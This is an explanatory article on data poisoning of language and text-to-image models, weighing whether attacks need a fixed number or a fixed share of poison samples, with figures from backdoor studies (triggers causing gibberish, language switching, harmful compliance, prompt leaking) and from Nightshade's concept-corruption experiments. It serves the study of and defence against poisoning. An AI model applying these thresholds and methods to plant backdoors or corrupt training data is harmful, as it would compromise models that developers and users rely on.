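# Poison Count or Poison Fraction: How Much Corrupted Data a Generative Model's Training Set Must Contain

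## What data poisoning is and how its amount is measured

Data poisoning is an attack in which someone adds or alters examples in a machine-learning model's training data so that the trained model does something its developers did not intend. The attacker needs only a way to get material into the data the developers collect, not access to their computers. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the attack taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, lists data poisoning, targeted poisoning and backdoor poisoning as separate threats to generative models, which produce text or images.

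Researchers disagree about how much of the training data an attacker must corrupt, partly because they have measured the amount in different units. The amount required could be a fixed share of the dataset or a fixed number of examples. The two may be similar in a dataset of a few thousand examples, but they can differ by orders of magnitude in one of several billion.

### How generative models learn from scraped data

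A language model learns from text cut into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The training software then computes a penalty called the loss, which is high when the model gave the actual next token a low probability. It adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers that determine its output) to reduce the loss. Pretraining, the long first stage, repeats this over billions or trillions of tokens. The training software processes a planted document in the same way as any other. The AI company Anthropic points out that pretraining text includes personal websites and blog posts, so anyone can publish something that may end up in it.

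A text-to-image diffusion model learns from pairs of images and captions. The training software adds random noise to each image, or in most current systems to a compressed numerical version of it, and the model estimates the noise from the noisy image and the caption. The word "dog" in a caption helps with that estimate only to the extent that images captioned with it have something in common, so the model learns to link the word to an appearance. To make a new picture, the trained model starts from pure noise and removes the estimated noise step by step, using the user's prompt as the caption. *Nightshade* (Shan, Ding and colleagues, 2023), a study of poisoning in such models, describes training sets of 500 million to 5 billion images scraped from the web. The people who assemble these sets typically use an automated filter to remove only the pairs whose captions have too little detail or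 fit the image badly.

The software averages the adjustments computed for a batch of examples, then updates the parameters once. The size of the update depends on a setting called the learning rate. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) describes a model named Chinchilla that was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. The batch size was 1.5 million tokens and doubled midway through the run, so there were more than 600,000 updates. If the run passes over its data once, a planted document contributes to only one of them. A document of 1,680 tokens would make up about a thousandth of a 1.5-million-token batch. Its effect on the parameters would also depend on when it appeared, because developers usually lower the learning rate as a run goes on.

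Poison can enter during training from scratch, continued training or fine-tuning. Training from scratch starts with random parameters. Continued training takes an already trained model and trains it further on new data. This is common because starting over is expensive. Shan and colleagues cite 150,000 hours of processor time, or about $600,000, for the first version of Stable Diffusion, a widely used image model. Versions 1.4, 1.5 and 2.1 each continued from an earlier version. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, chosen dataset to produce a particular behaviour, such as following instructions or refusing harmful requests.

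### Concept corruption and backdoors

A poison sample is one training example that an attacker has planted or altered. For a language model, this is a document; for a text-to-image model, it is an image with its caption. There are two types of attack, which differ in what the samples have to achieve.

Concept corruption makes a model produce the wrong content for an ordinary prompt. A concept here is a word or idea, such as "dog" or "cubism", that a text-to-image model links to images. In an example from Shan and colleagues, the attacker wants the model to draw cats when asked for dogs, so "a dog running in snow" yields a cat in snow. Every user who asks for a dog is affected. The poison must therefore overcome all the clean pictures of dogs in the training set, each of which moves the model's parameters back towards the correct link. Competing clean data are clean samples that, like these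 pictures, counteract the poison for the same inputs.

A backdoor is a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger, which is a phrase or pattern the attacker chooses. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, studied backdoors that make a language model emit gibberish, switch from English to German, or comply with a harmful request that it would otherwise refuse. The attacker wants the model to work normally the rest of the time so that a developer who tests it on ordinary prompts notices nothing. An attacker can also pick a trigger so odd that it hardly occurs in clean documents, which then contain almost no examples of what should follow it to compete with the poisoned ones.

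The separation is imperfect. In the fine-tuning experiments of Souly and colleagues, the clean data include harmful questions without the trigger, followed by refusals, and these inputs are nearly the same as the poisoned ones. A model can still fit both kinds of sample by using the trigger to tell them apart. It has no such cue when the bare word "dog" captions dogs in some pairs and cats in others, so it cannot fit them all.

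### Measures of the amount

Four symbols cover the quantities at issue:

- P is the poison count, the absolute number of poison samples in the training data.
- N is the size of the whole training set, clean and poison samples together. P/N is the whole-dataset fraction.
- N_C is the number of clean samples related to a concept C. P/N_C is the concept ratio.
- P* is the success threshold, the smallest poison count that reaches a stated attack success rate in a given setting.

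The literature has no common notation. Souly and colleagues use N for the poison count, while Hoffmann and colleagues use it for the number of model parameters.

Suppose a training set holds a million captioned images, 2,000 of which relate to dogs, and an attacker adds 100 poison samples aimed at "dog". The whole-dataset fraction is about 0.01%, while the concept ratio is 5%. The two figures usually differ widely because most concepts appear in only a small share of the captions, which Shan and colleagues call concept sparsity. The concept ratio also depends on which captions count as related to the concept. Counting only captions with the word "dog" gives a smaller N_C, and so a larger ratio, than also counting those with "puppy".

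When an attack targets no particular concept and uses no trigger, the natural measure is the poisoned fraction of the whole dataset, because there is no smaller body of data to compare the poison with. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (Halder, Dey and Pehlevan, 2026) defines the poison rate ε as the probability that each training sample comes from the poison distribution rather than the clean one. The paper measures the effect of poisoning as the relative rise in perplexity on clean text, where perplexity is a measure of how badly a model predicts a text.

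For language models, the poison fraction can be a share of documents or of tokens, and the two differ when poisoned documents are longer or shorter than average. A count of poisoned documents also doesn't reflect their length. Anthropic says that an attacker who could guarantee one poisoned web page a place in the training data could make the page bigger, which would add poison without raising the count.

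In continued training, the poison fraction can be measured against the new data alone or against all the data the model has been trained on. A hundred poison samples among 100,000 new image-caption pairs are 0.1% of the new data. If the original training covered 600 million pairs, the same hundred are roughly 0.00002% of all the training data. Both figures are correct, so a percentage is of little use unless its denominator is stated.

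The attack success rate is the share of test prompts on which the model does what the attacker wanted, by a criterion the researchers choose. Shan and colleagues prompted a poisoned model with phrases such as "a photo of" the concept, generated 1,000 images, and used an automatic classifier to assign each one to an object or a style. They counted the attack as successful whenever an image was classified as something other than the requested concept, even if it didn't show the attacker's intended substitute. Because classifiers and image models both make mistakes, even unpoisoned models have a success rate above zero on this test, but it was below 8% for the four models in the study. The researchers also asked people to rate how well the images fitted the prompts.

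For a language-switching backdoor, Souly and colleagues count the responses in which the trigger changes the language. They separately record how often the model behaves normally when the trigger is absent and when a similar phrase replaces it. For their gibberish backdoor, they instead measure how much the trigger raises the perplexity of the output, and treat a rise of more than 50 as a successful attack.

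A success threshold is therefore hard to interpret without its conditions. P* is generally higher for a 90% success rate than for 50%, and it can change with the learning rate, the stage of training and the behaviour the attacker wants. Experiments also usually narrow P* only to a range. If an attack fails with 40 samples and works with 80, and nobody has tested a number in between, P* lies somewhere in that range.

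### Why training data grow with the model

Hoffmann and colleagues asked how a developer with a fixed computing budget should divide it between a larger model and more training text. They trained over 400 language models, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. One of their three methods was to fit the final loss L with the formula

L = E + A/M^α + B/T^β

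in which M is the number of parameters, T the number of training tokens, and E the loss that would remain even for a perfect model. A, B, α and β are constants that the researchers estimate from the training runs. The computation a run requires is roughly 6 × M × T operations, so at a fixed budget a larger model means less text.

The loss is lowest where αA/M^α equals βB/T^β. At that point, making the model slightly larger would lower the loss exactly as much as the resulting cut in training text would raise it. The estimates of α and β are close, and if they are equal the condition reduces to T/M = (B/A)^(1/α), a constant. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) gives values that reproduce the usual figure of 20 tokens per parameter, with α at about 0.35 and B about 2.85 times A.

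This is the Chinchilla rule, named after the 70-billion-parameter model that Hoffmann and colleagues trained on 1.4 trillion tokens to test their prediction. They estimated that a model with 1 billion parameters should be trained on 20.2 billion tokens, and one with 10 billion parameters on 205.1 billion. For a tenfold larger computing budget, earlier advice recommended a model 5.5 times as large and only 1.8 times as much text, whereas under the Chinchilla rule both grow by a factor of about 3.2. If developers had kept to the older advice, datasets would have grown slowly, and the choice between measuring poison as a count and measuring it as a fraction would matter less.

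The ratio of 20 tokens per parameter is a rule of thumb. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt, notes that other researchers also found that data and parameters should grow at about the same rate, but that one analysis found a lower optimal ratio for higher-quality data. Developers also exceed the ratio on purpose, because a small model with extra training is cheaper to run than a large one. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), the 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3 had roughly 1,900 tokens per parameter. Poisoning researchers nonetheless use the rule to size their experiments. For instance, *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) pairs models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters with 15, 40 and 100 billion tokens, a little above 20 per parameter, and reports both the number of poison documents and their rate.

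In the experiments of Souly and colleagues, poison documents average about 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contain about 420,000 tokens. Under the Chinchilla rule, a 600-million-parameter model needs 12 billion training tokens and a 13-billion-parameter model 260 billion.

| | 600 million parameters | 13 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Training tokens | 12 billion | 260 billion |
| Tokens in 250 poison documents | 420,000 | 420,000 |
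| Whole-dataset fraction, in tokens | 0.0035% | 0.00016% |
| Documents needed to make up 0.0035% | 250 | about 5,400 |

The poison count is the same in both runs, but the fraction differs about twentyfold. An attacker who moves from the small model to the large one must publish about 5,400 documents instead of 250 if the attack depends on the fraction, but still only 250 if it depends on the count.

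One way to describe how P* depends on N is to let P* be proportional to N^γ. If γ is 1, the attacker needs a fixed share of the dataset, and if γ is 0, a fixed number of poison samples. At γ = 0.5, a tenfold larger dataset would require about 3.2 times as many poison samples. A single exponent may not hold across all sizes or for both types of attack.

Researchers testing this question have to specify what else grows with N. Under the Chinchilla rule, a larger dataset comes with a larger model, so a change in P* could be due to either unless the researchers also vary the data while keeping the model fixed. For concept corruption, the composition of the new data also matters. If a dataset grows tenfold with the same mix of subjects, N_C also grows tenfold, and an attack that needs a fixed concept ratio needs ten times as much poison. If the added images have nothing to do with dogs, N_C for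 "dog" doesn't change, and an attack on "dog" that depends only on the concept ratio would need no more poison than before.

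## The share of the whole dataset: why poisoning was measured in percentages

Souly and colleagues point out that, before 2025, studies of poisoning during pretraining assumed that the attacker controls a fixed percentage of the data. This amounts to assuming that the exponent γ is 1. The assumption rests on an argument about averages that holds for some kinds of damage but not others.

### The averaging argument

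Training minimises the average loss over all N samples, so each sample has a weight of 1/N. If f is the whole-dataset fraction P/N, the average loss is

(1 − f) × L_clean + f × L_poison

in which L_clean and L_poison are the average losses on the clean samples and on the poison. When P stays fixed and N grows, f shrinks and the poison term contributes less and less to the total. To keep the same influence, the attacker would have to add poison in proportion to N.

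This does establish something about the average. Suppose training finds the model with the lowest total loss. On the mixture of clean and poison data, that model must do at least as well as the best model for the clean data alone. Rearranging the inequality shows that its loss on clean data exceeds the lowest possible value by at most

G × f/(1 − f)

where G is the difference between the two models' losses on the poison. In the largest run of Souly and colleagues, poison made up 0.00016% of the tokens. G could be as high as 10 per token, which would mean that the poisoned model typically gave the poison tokens probabilities 22,000 times higher than the clean model did. Even then, the loss on clean text could rise by only 0.000016.

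But a tiny change in the average can hide a large change on a few inputs. If pictures of dogs are a share s of the clean data, the whole increase in a flexible model's loss could fall on them, raising their loss by up to 1/s times the limit for the average. When f is small, f/s is roughly P/N_C, so the concept ratio limits the damage to "dog". For a trigger that never occurs in clean data, s is zero and the argument sets no limit.

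The argument therefore needs a further premise: that clean data cover the inputs the attacker cares about, and that this coverage grows with N. Suppose a phrase occurs P times in poison documents, always followed by German, and K times in clean documents, always followed by English. If q is the probability of German that the model assigns after this phrase, the part of the average loss that depends on q is

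−(P/N) log q − (K/N) log(1 − q)

which is lowest at q = P/(P + K). N has cancelled out. If the phrase is common, K grows with the dataset and q falls towards zero, as the averaging argument predicts. If the phrase is a trigger that no clean document contains, K is zero and q is 1 for a dataset of any size. This calculation concerns only the best possible fit. A real model makes a limited number of updates and uses the same parameters for many inputs, so the calculation doesn't show how many poison samples are enough.

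### How much malicious data a learner can tolerate

Theorists had studied the question for classifiers long before anyone trained a large language model. Leslie Valiant proposed a model of malicious errors in 1985, and Kearns and Li (1993), in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, worked out its limits. In this model, a learner must identify an unknown category from positive and negative examples. Each example is genuine with probability 1 − r and otherwise comes from an adversary who has unlimited computing power and knows the category, the distribution of genuine examples and the internal state of the learner. The learner must, with high probability, find a rule with an error rate below e on the genuine positive examples and also on the genuine negative ones.

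Kearns and Li proved that, for all but trivial families of categories, no learner can do this unless r is below e/(1 + e). A learner that may make 10% errors can thus tolerate at most about 9% malicious examples. The proof uses two categories that the adversary can make indistinguishable. In the first, an item u is a positive example that appears with probability e, and an item w is a negative one. In the second, u and w are swapped. When the first category is true, the adversary inserts w among the positive examples, and when the second is true, it inserts u. The genuine item then appears with frequency (1 − r)e and the planted one with frequency r, and these are equal at r = e/(1 + e). The adversary can do the same with the negative examples, so both categories produce the same data and the learner can only guess between them, however many examples it receives.

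A larger sample can still help below the limit. According to *Noise-tolerant Learning Near the Information-theoretic Bound*, a learner that faces a malicious rate only Δ below the limit needs at least on the order of e/Δ² + d/Δ examples, where d measures how rich the family of categories is. Kearns and Li also proved that if r is below e/4, any rule that nearly minimises disagreements with a large enough sample is accurate enough. A fixed number of poison samples makes up a vanishing share of a growing dataset, so it can't keep such a learner above a chosen error rate indefinitely. Theorists still use this model, and *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (2025) compares it with another model of adversarial errors.

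These results support the use of percentages, but only for errors on genuine examples. Kearns and Li remark that a learner may "ignore" extremely rare examples because they contribute so little to its error. Backdoors involve such rare inputs. A classifier that fails only on a trigger absent from the genuine data would count as a success because it makes no error by this definition.

Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022), in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning*, avoid this problem by considering one test input at a time. Let n be the number of clean samples that the most data-efficient learner needs to predict that input correctly. They conjecture that no defence can tolerate more than on the order of N/n poison samples in a training set of size N. If n is 1,000, the limit is on the order of 1,000 poison samples in a dataset of a million, and a million in a dataset of a billion. The tolerable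 fraction is about 1/n in both cases.

The intuition is that a random draw of n samples from the training set contains about n × P/N poison samples. Once P reaches N/n, a learner can no longer expect to draw enough data for the task without drawing poison too. Wang and colleagues proved the relationship for three kinds of classification problem:

- matching groups of inputs to labels one to one;
- memorising unrelated inputs;
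- separating overlapping clouds of points with a Gaussian distribution.

For other tasks it remains a conjecture. It also assumes a strong adversary who knows the distribution of the clean data and can remove samples as well as insert them.

Some theoretical work suggests that the fraction of poison an attacker needs can shrink as the dataset grows. Wang and colleagues cite an attack by Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody that replaces roughly √N samples, which corresponds to γ = 0.5. It applies when the attacker already has a non-negligible chance of success without poisoning anything. But they also cite a result by Gao, Karbasi and Mahmoody suggesting that a defence exists whenever the number of poison samples grows more slowly than N.

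### Why ordinary training can fail sooner

The conjecture limits how much poison the best possible defence can tolerate. Ordinary training can't tolerate more than that, but it may tolerate far less. The conjecture is therefore compatible with the pattern Souly and colleagues report for backdoors, in which the success threshold stays at a few hundred samples while N/n rises into the millions.

Deep Partition Aggregation, the defence that comes close to the conjectured limit, works very differently from normal training. It splits the training set into parts, trains a separate classifier on each and takes a majority vote. Each poison sample lands in only one part, so it can change only one vote. If each classifier needs n samples to be reliable, a training set of N samples can be split into N/n parts, and the defence can withstand on the order of N/n poison samples. Wang and colleagues tested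 whether classifiers that need less data make the defence stronger, using two sets of labelled images. They trained the classifiers on altered copies of the images, which let each one learn from fewer originals. With more and smaller parts, the number of poison samples that the defence could provably withstand doubled on one dataset and tripled on the other, at the same accuracy.

Developers of language models normally train one model on all the data, so a poison document can influence the whole system. Partitioning the data would also lower quality. To guarantee that most parts stay clean when each of 250 poison documents could land in a different part, a developer would need more than 500 parts. With 260 billion training tokens, each part would hold about 520 million, which under the Chinchilla rule suits a model of only 26 million parameters. The method would also have to work for text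 generation as well as classification.

### The percentages that researchers used

Shan and colleagues list the shares of poisoned data that earlier research considered necessary. Attacking a classifier was thought to require poisoning more than 5% of the training set for a backdoor and 20% for an indiscriminate attack, which aims to lower accuracy in general. One backdoor attack on a diffusion model required poisoning half the dataset. The denominator for the 20% figure is unclear, because the paper gives it once as a share of the training set and once as a ratio of poison to clean samples, which would be about 17% of the whole.

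At the 5% figure, poisoning a dataset of 600 million captioned images would take 30 million poison samples. Calculations like this led to the common assumption that poisoning large diffusion models was infeasible. But the percentage came from classifiers with much smaller training sets, and applying it to web-scale datasets is valid only if an attack's success depends on the fraction of poisoned data rather than the number of poison samples.

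*Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (Zhang, Rando and colleagues, 2024) used a much smaller share, 0.1% of pretraining tokens, on the grounds that an attacker could plausibly control that much. Carlini and colleagues had estimated that an attacker could alter at least 6.5% of English Wikipedia just before the site's regular data snapshots. Wikipedia supplied 4.3% of the pretraining data for OLMo, an open language model, so an attacker could poison up to 0.27% of that dataset through Wikipedia. The 0.1% figure is therefore an estimate of how much data an attacker could poison, and the smallest share needed for a successful attack could be much lower.

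The researchers trained models of five sizes, from 604 million to 7 billion parameters, on 100 billion tokens each. They then fine-tuned them into chat assistants before testing four attacks:

| Attack | Trigger | Result with 0.1% poison |
|---|---|---|
| Produce gibberish | Yes | Up to 100% of responses were gibberish |
| Repeat the user's prompt, which may contain private text | Yes | Above 1 billion parameters, models leaked more than clean models did under a hand-written extraction prompt |
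| Comply with harmful requests | Yes | No consistent rise in unsafe answers, though the trigger often made responses incoherent |
| Prefer a chosen product or a false fact | No | Models favoured the attacker's choice more often on new questions |

For the gibberish attack, they also trained models with 0.01%, 0.001% and 0.0001% poison. At 0.01% the results were similar to those at 0.1%, and the attack still clearly worked at 0.001%, or one token in 100,000.

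### Count and fraction in a dataset of fixed size

Zhang and colleagues used 100 billion tokens in every run, so 0.001% always meant a million poison tokens, and cutting the fraction to a tenth also cut the count to a tenth. Their experiment therefore can't show whether the attack needs at most 0.001% of the data or at most a million tokens. For a dataset of 10 trillion tokens, the first reading gives a limit of 100 million poison tokens, while the second still gives a million. Varying the size of the model doesn't distinguish between the two readings if the dataset stays the same.

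The same confound affects studies of later training stages. Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonBench*, poisoned preference data, which consist of pairs of responses with a label for the better one. In one attack, they edited the preferred responses so that a trigger would make the model mention a chosen name, such as Tesla. They varied the poisoned share r of one dataset from 0.01% to 5% and fitted a formula to the frequency F of the name in the output. For Phi-2, a small language model, the result was

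log F = 93.94r − 7.22

so each additional percentage point of poison multiplied the frequency by about 2.6. The formula accounted for 99% of the variation in log F. But r is P/N, and N was constant, so a formula in P with a slope of 93.94/N would fit exactly as well. The close fit is evidence that more poison has more effect, and it gives no reason to prefer either measure.

Other results from Fu and colleagues show that the percentage of poisoned data alone predicts little about an attack's effect. With 3% of the data poisoned, the average increase in mentions ranged from under 1 percentage point to about 82 across the 22 models they tested. The effect also depended on the trigger: in Llama 3 8B, the increase for Tesla was 5.6 points when the trigger was an ordinary question and 96.6 points when it was a computer command that didn't fit the conversation. Out-of-place triggers tended to work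 better. This fits the point about coverage, because clean data contain fewer competing examples of an odd phrase, although the triggers also differed in other ways.

When a dataset is small, either a count or a percentage can seem a natural way to measure poison. *Learning to Poison Large Language Models for Downstream Manipulation* (2024) reports a high attack success rate with 40 poison samples, which were 1% of the training set. Percentages have still remained the convention. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) recorded each study on a form with an entry for the amount of poison "reported as percentage". *PoisonForge* (2026), a benchmark for attacks on instruction-tuned models, sets the poison at 1%, except in a preliminary test at 2%.

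### Damage to average quality

The fraction is still the right starting point when the attacker wants to make a model worse for everyone, because the poison has to compete with clean data on every subject, and the amount of clean data grows with N. A limit for a single test input can understate how much poison such an attack needs. *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?* (2023) raises this objection to the Lethal Dose Conjecture, since different test inputs may require different poison samples and one poison set may be unable to corrupt them all.

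Recent experiments show that poisoning can produce a targeted behaviour with little effect on a model's average quality. With 1% poison, 11 of the 12 models in *PoisonForge* had an attack success rate above 70% in their most susceptible configuration, yet scores on standard benchmarks fell by at most 1 percentage point. Zhang and colleagues found that models given the gibberish backdoor with 0.1% poison produced normal text when the trigger was absent. These attacks were meant to leave ordinary behaviour intact, so we can't infer from them how much poison an attacker would need to degrade the whole model.

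## The ratio within one concept: evidence from diffusion models

In concept corruption, an attack on "dog" competes mainly with pictures of dogs and similar animals. For most concepts, such related images are a tiny part of the training set.

### How much clean data a concept has

Shan and colleagues measured how often each concept appears in LAION-Aesthetic, a widely used open dataset of 600 million captioned images. They treated every noun in the captions as a concept. More than 92% of these concepts each appeared in under 0.04% of the captions, or fewer than 240,000. "Dog" was more common, at 0.1%.

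The researchers also made a wider count that included related words, such as "puppy" for "dog". They found these using CLIP, a model that represents words and images as lists of numbers, with similar items close together. They counted two words as related if the distance between them was under 4.8, a cutoff based on typical distances between synonyms. The wider count raised the share of "fantasy" in the dataset only from 0.040% to 0.047%, but it raised the share of "portrait" from 0.17% to 3.28%. Even on this count, over 92% of concepts each made up less than 0.2% of the data.

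Shan and colleagues say that one concept generally has thousands of clean samples. This may be true of most nouns, but some words common in prompts have far more. On the wider count, LAION-Aesthetic has about 282,000 images related to "fantasy" and almost 20 million related to "portrait".

The researchers hypothesized that an attacker needs only enough poison to offset the clean data for the target concept and its close relatives. A model learns little about what a dog looks like from a picture captioned "a red bus", so that picture should do little to protect "dog" from poisoning. If this is right, the relevant denominator is N_C, the number of related clean samples, rather than the size of the whole dataset.

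### Mismatched captions

Shan and colleagues began with a simple attack that paired captions about one concept with pictures of another. They targeted 121 concepts: 91 everyday objects and 30 art styles.

They trained one model from scratch on 1 million image-caption pairs from the Conceptual Captions dataset. Each training run took eight days on a single high-end graphics processor, which helps explain why earlier researchers hadn't tried poisoning a diffusion model this way. The training data contained an average of 2,260 clean samples related to each target concept.

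With 500 mismatched samples, the attack success rate was 77% according to a CLIP-based classifier and 82% according to human raters. With 1,000 samples, it rose to 92% and 98%. The concept ratio was about 22% with 500 samples and 44% with 1,000, but the poison made up only 0.05% and 0.1% of the whole dataset.

The researchers also tested continued training on three existing models: Stable Diffusion 2, the larger Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL) and DeepFloyd, which has a different design. This training used 100,000 clean pairs according to the paper’s main text, but 50,000 according to its appendix. Shan’s (2025) doctoral thesis, *Protecting and Empowering Stakeholders in Today’s AI Ecosystem*, includes the same experiments and also gives 100,000.

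These models were somewhat harder to corrupt. In SDXL, 500 mismatched samples had only a weak effect. The success rate reached 85% with 750 samples and exceeded 90% with 1,000.

Shan and colleagues tested whether scarce clean data makes a concept vulnerable by comparing 15 objects that appeared at different frequencies in the training data. The simple attack worked better on rarer objects. Its success correlated strongly with the wider count of related samples but only weakly with the number of captions containing the exact word. This supports including related words in N_C.

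Art styles were easier to corrupt than objects. The researchers suggest this is because a style usually affects the whole image, while an object occupies only part of it. A concept's threshold therefore depends on more than its amount of clean data.

### Optimised poison samples

Clean pictures of dogs vary in breed, pose and background, and their captions often mention other things, so the changes they make to a model's parameters partly cancel out. Nightshade, the optimised attack the paper is named after, uses poison samples that are more consistent with each other, so their effects add up. Its images also look like ordinary pictures of the concept in the caption, which makes them harder for people and automated filters to detect.

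Nightshade needed far fewer samples than the simple attack. With 50, its success rate was about 70–80%. The paper gives these results for SDXL, as judged by the classifier:

| Poison samples | Success rate on the target concept | Success rate on closely related concepts | Success rate on distant concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 85% | 76% | 5% |
| 200 | 96% | 94% | 5% |
| 300 | 97% | 96% | 6% |

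The closely related concepts are those within a distance of 3 from the target in CLIP's representation, and the distant ones are more than 9 away. A rate of 5% or 6% is within the range of errors that unpoisoned models make on this test. Between distances of 3 and 9, the damage decreased gradually. With 200 samples, the success rate was 79% at distances of 3 to 6 and 36% at distances of 6 to 9. Poisoning "dog" therefore also corrupts "puppy", which is further evidence that a model doesn't learn each word separately.

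The paper reports a 91% success rate with 200 samples in another test of SDXL. The threshold for 90% success in this model is therefore between 100 and 200 samples, although Shan and colleagues summarise the attack as needing about 100.

Fewer poisoned samples can still do damage that the success rate doesn't measure. Among images that the classifier had accepted as correct, human raters considered only 40% usable after an attack with 25 samples and 20% after one with 50. Some of these images showed recognisable but malformed objects, such as a dog with six legs.

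The low thresholds also depend on what the attacker knows. In the main experiments, the attacker prepared the poison with a clean copy of the target model. When Shan and colleagues prepared it with a different model, the success rate with 200 samples ranged from 72% to 90%, depending on the pair of models. For attacks on SDXL, the rate was 91% with poison made using SDXL itself and 72% with poison made using the smaller model they had trained from scratch.

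The thesis adds a comparison with Glaze, a tool from the same research group that alters artworks to prevent models from imitating an artist's style. When Shan adapted Glaze's method to attack a concept, the attack needed about 800 samples to succeed, similar to the number of mismatched samples the simple attack needed. Any threshold, whether a count or a ratio, therefore depends on the method of attack.

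### A constant ratio to related clean data

The experiments described so far give the number of poison samples that worked for particular amounts of clean data. To find out how the threshold changes, Shan and colleagues took the from-scratch setup and added clean samples related to the target concept. They then recorded how many Nightshade samples it took to exceed a 90% success rate. The number rose linearly with the amount of related clean data and averaged about 2% of it:

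P* ≈ 0.02 × N_C

Shan plots the number of poison samples an attacker needs against the number of related clean samples. The fitted line runs from 100 poison samples at 5,000 clean samples to 2,000 poison samples at 100,000 clean samples.

The ratio of poison to related clean data at the threshold is constant, so twenty times as much clean data requires twenty times as much poison. If the threshold amount of poison is proportional to N_C^γ, then γ is about 1, which corresponds to a fixed share.

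The result is also inconsistent with the threshold being a fixed share of the whole dataset. The training set started with 1 million pairs, so adding up to 100,000 related samples made it at most about 10% larger. But on the fitted line, the poison needed rises from about 0.01% of the whole dataset to about 0.18%. A developer who knew only the total number of images couldn't have predicted the threshold.

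The experiment didn't vary the unrelated data, so it doesn't test the prediction that adding unrelated pictures would barely change the threshold. Testing this would require increasing N while holding N_C fixed.

A ratio of 2% is surprisingly low if poison and clean samples have equal influence. The formula for a phrase with two possible continuations, q = P/(P + K), gives the poisoned outcome a probability of only about 2% when there are 2 poison samples for every 100 clean ones. For a 90% probability, the poison would have to outnumber the clean samples nine to one. We can adjust the formula by giving each poison sample the weight of w clean ones:

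q = wP/(wP + K)

With P at 2% of K and q at 90%, w is 450. The same calculation for 1,000 mismatched samples against 2,260 clean ones, with a success rate of 92%, gives a w of about 26. The comparison is rough, because the success rate also counts images that show neither concept, and a diffusion model needn't reproduce the proportions in its training data. But the formula shows how highly effective poison can still be subject to a ratio. If w is constant, q depends only on P/K, so the threshold rises in proportion to the clean data however large w is.

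The fit is less accurate for small amounts of clean data. The original training set averages 2,260 related samples per concept, which is below the range in the chart. Under the 2% relation, 45 poison samples should be enough to exceed 90% success, but 50 achieved only about 70–80%. With 200, the success rate for this model was 96%. The threshold for 90% success is therefore between 50 and 200 samples, or about 2% to 9% of the related clean data.

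One possible reason is that an attack needs some minimum number of samples in addition to the 2%. A minimum of several dozen would matter a great deal when the predicted threshold is 45 but would be hard to notice when it is 2,000. Another possible reason is that concepts with many more than 2,260 related samples would need more poison, which would lower the average success rate. The published results don't distinguish between these explanations.

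### What 2% would mean in a web-scale dataset

The relation gives very different numbers for different concepts in LAION-Aesthetic. The table uses the wider count of related samples because the fit used the same kind of count.

| Concept | Share of the dataset | Related clean samples | Poison needed at 2% | Related samples compared with the largest number tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alien | 0.012% | 72,000 | about 1,400 | 0.7 times |
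| Fantasy | 0.047% | 282,000 | about 5,600 | 2.8 times |
| Dragon | 0.104% | 624,000 | about 12,500 | 6 times |
| Portrait | 3.28% | 19.7 million | about 394,000 | 197 times |

The figures for "fantasy", "portrait" and "dragon" are extrapolations far outside the tested range. The figure for "alien" falls within the range for related data, but it is for a dataset 600 times larger than the experiment's. Nobody trained a model from scratch on 600 million pairs to check these predictions.

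The choice of denominator matters most when a concept has many related ones. About 1 million clean samples have captions containing the word "portrait", so a 2% threshold is about 20,000 samples. Including related concepts in the count makes the threshold 19 times higher. For "fantasy", the same change raises the threshold only from 4,800 to about 5,600.

If the relation held at this scale, attacking "fantasy" would take less than 0.001% of the dataset, far below the 5% that earlier research on classifiers suggested. That is still thousands of images, far more than the 100 for which Nightshade became known. If the dataset were ten times larger with the same mix of subjects, the attack would take about 56,000 images.

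### Poisoning many concepts at once

An attacker who wants to damage a whole model could poison many concepts separately. Shan and colleagues tested this by choosing nouns at random and adding 100 Nightshade samples for each. They used two standard scores. One measures how well images match their prompts (higher is better), and the other, the Fréchet inception distance (FID), measures how much generated images differ from real ones (lower is better).

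| Model | Poisoned concepts | Match with prompts | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| SDXL | 0 | 0.33 | 15.0 |
| SDXL | 250 | 0.24 | 39.6 |
| SDXL | 500 | 0.21 | 47.4 |
| Trained from scratch | 0 | 0.31 | 17.2 |
| Trained from scratch | 500 | 0.24 | 36.1 |
| Random noise | – | 0.20 | 49.4 |

With 250 poisoned concepts, SDXL scored worse than AttnGAN, an image generator from 2017. The damage extended to prompts that no attack had targeted, including "a person" and "a painting". Shan and colleagues say they don't fully understand why. The thesis suggests that the poison interferes with the part of the model that connects words to regions of the image, making it harder for the model to learn any link between text and pictures.

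Although the attack used few samples per concept, the total was large. Attacking 250 concepts with 100 samples each takes 25,000 poison samples, which make up 20% of the new data when added to an update of 100,000 clean pairs, or a third when added to 50,000. For the model trained from scratch, attacking 500 concepts required 50,000 samples, almost 5% of the training set. These results are consistent with the view that degrading a whole model requires poisoning a substantial share of the data it is currently learning from. They don't show that a few thousand images could ruin a model trained on a web-scale dataset.

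### Two denominators in continued training

The 2% relation comes from models trained from scratch. In continued training, it's unclear which clean data to count. Shan and colleagues report that the original training data of the three existing models contained an average of 986,000 related clean samples per concept. SDXL was trained on its developer's internal dataset, so its figure is presumably an estimate.

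The new data contained far fewer related samples. If they were as common in the update as in an original dataset of 600 million, they made up about 0.16% of the update, so a random update of 100,000 pairs would contain about 160 for an average target concept.

| Clean data counted | Related clean samples | Prediction at 2% | 100 poison samples as a concept ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original training data | 986,000 | about 19,700 | 0.01% |
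| Update of 100,000 pairs | about 160 | 3 | about 60% |
| Update of 50,000 pairs | about 80 | 2 | about 120% |

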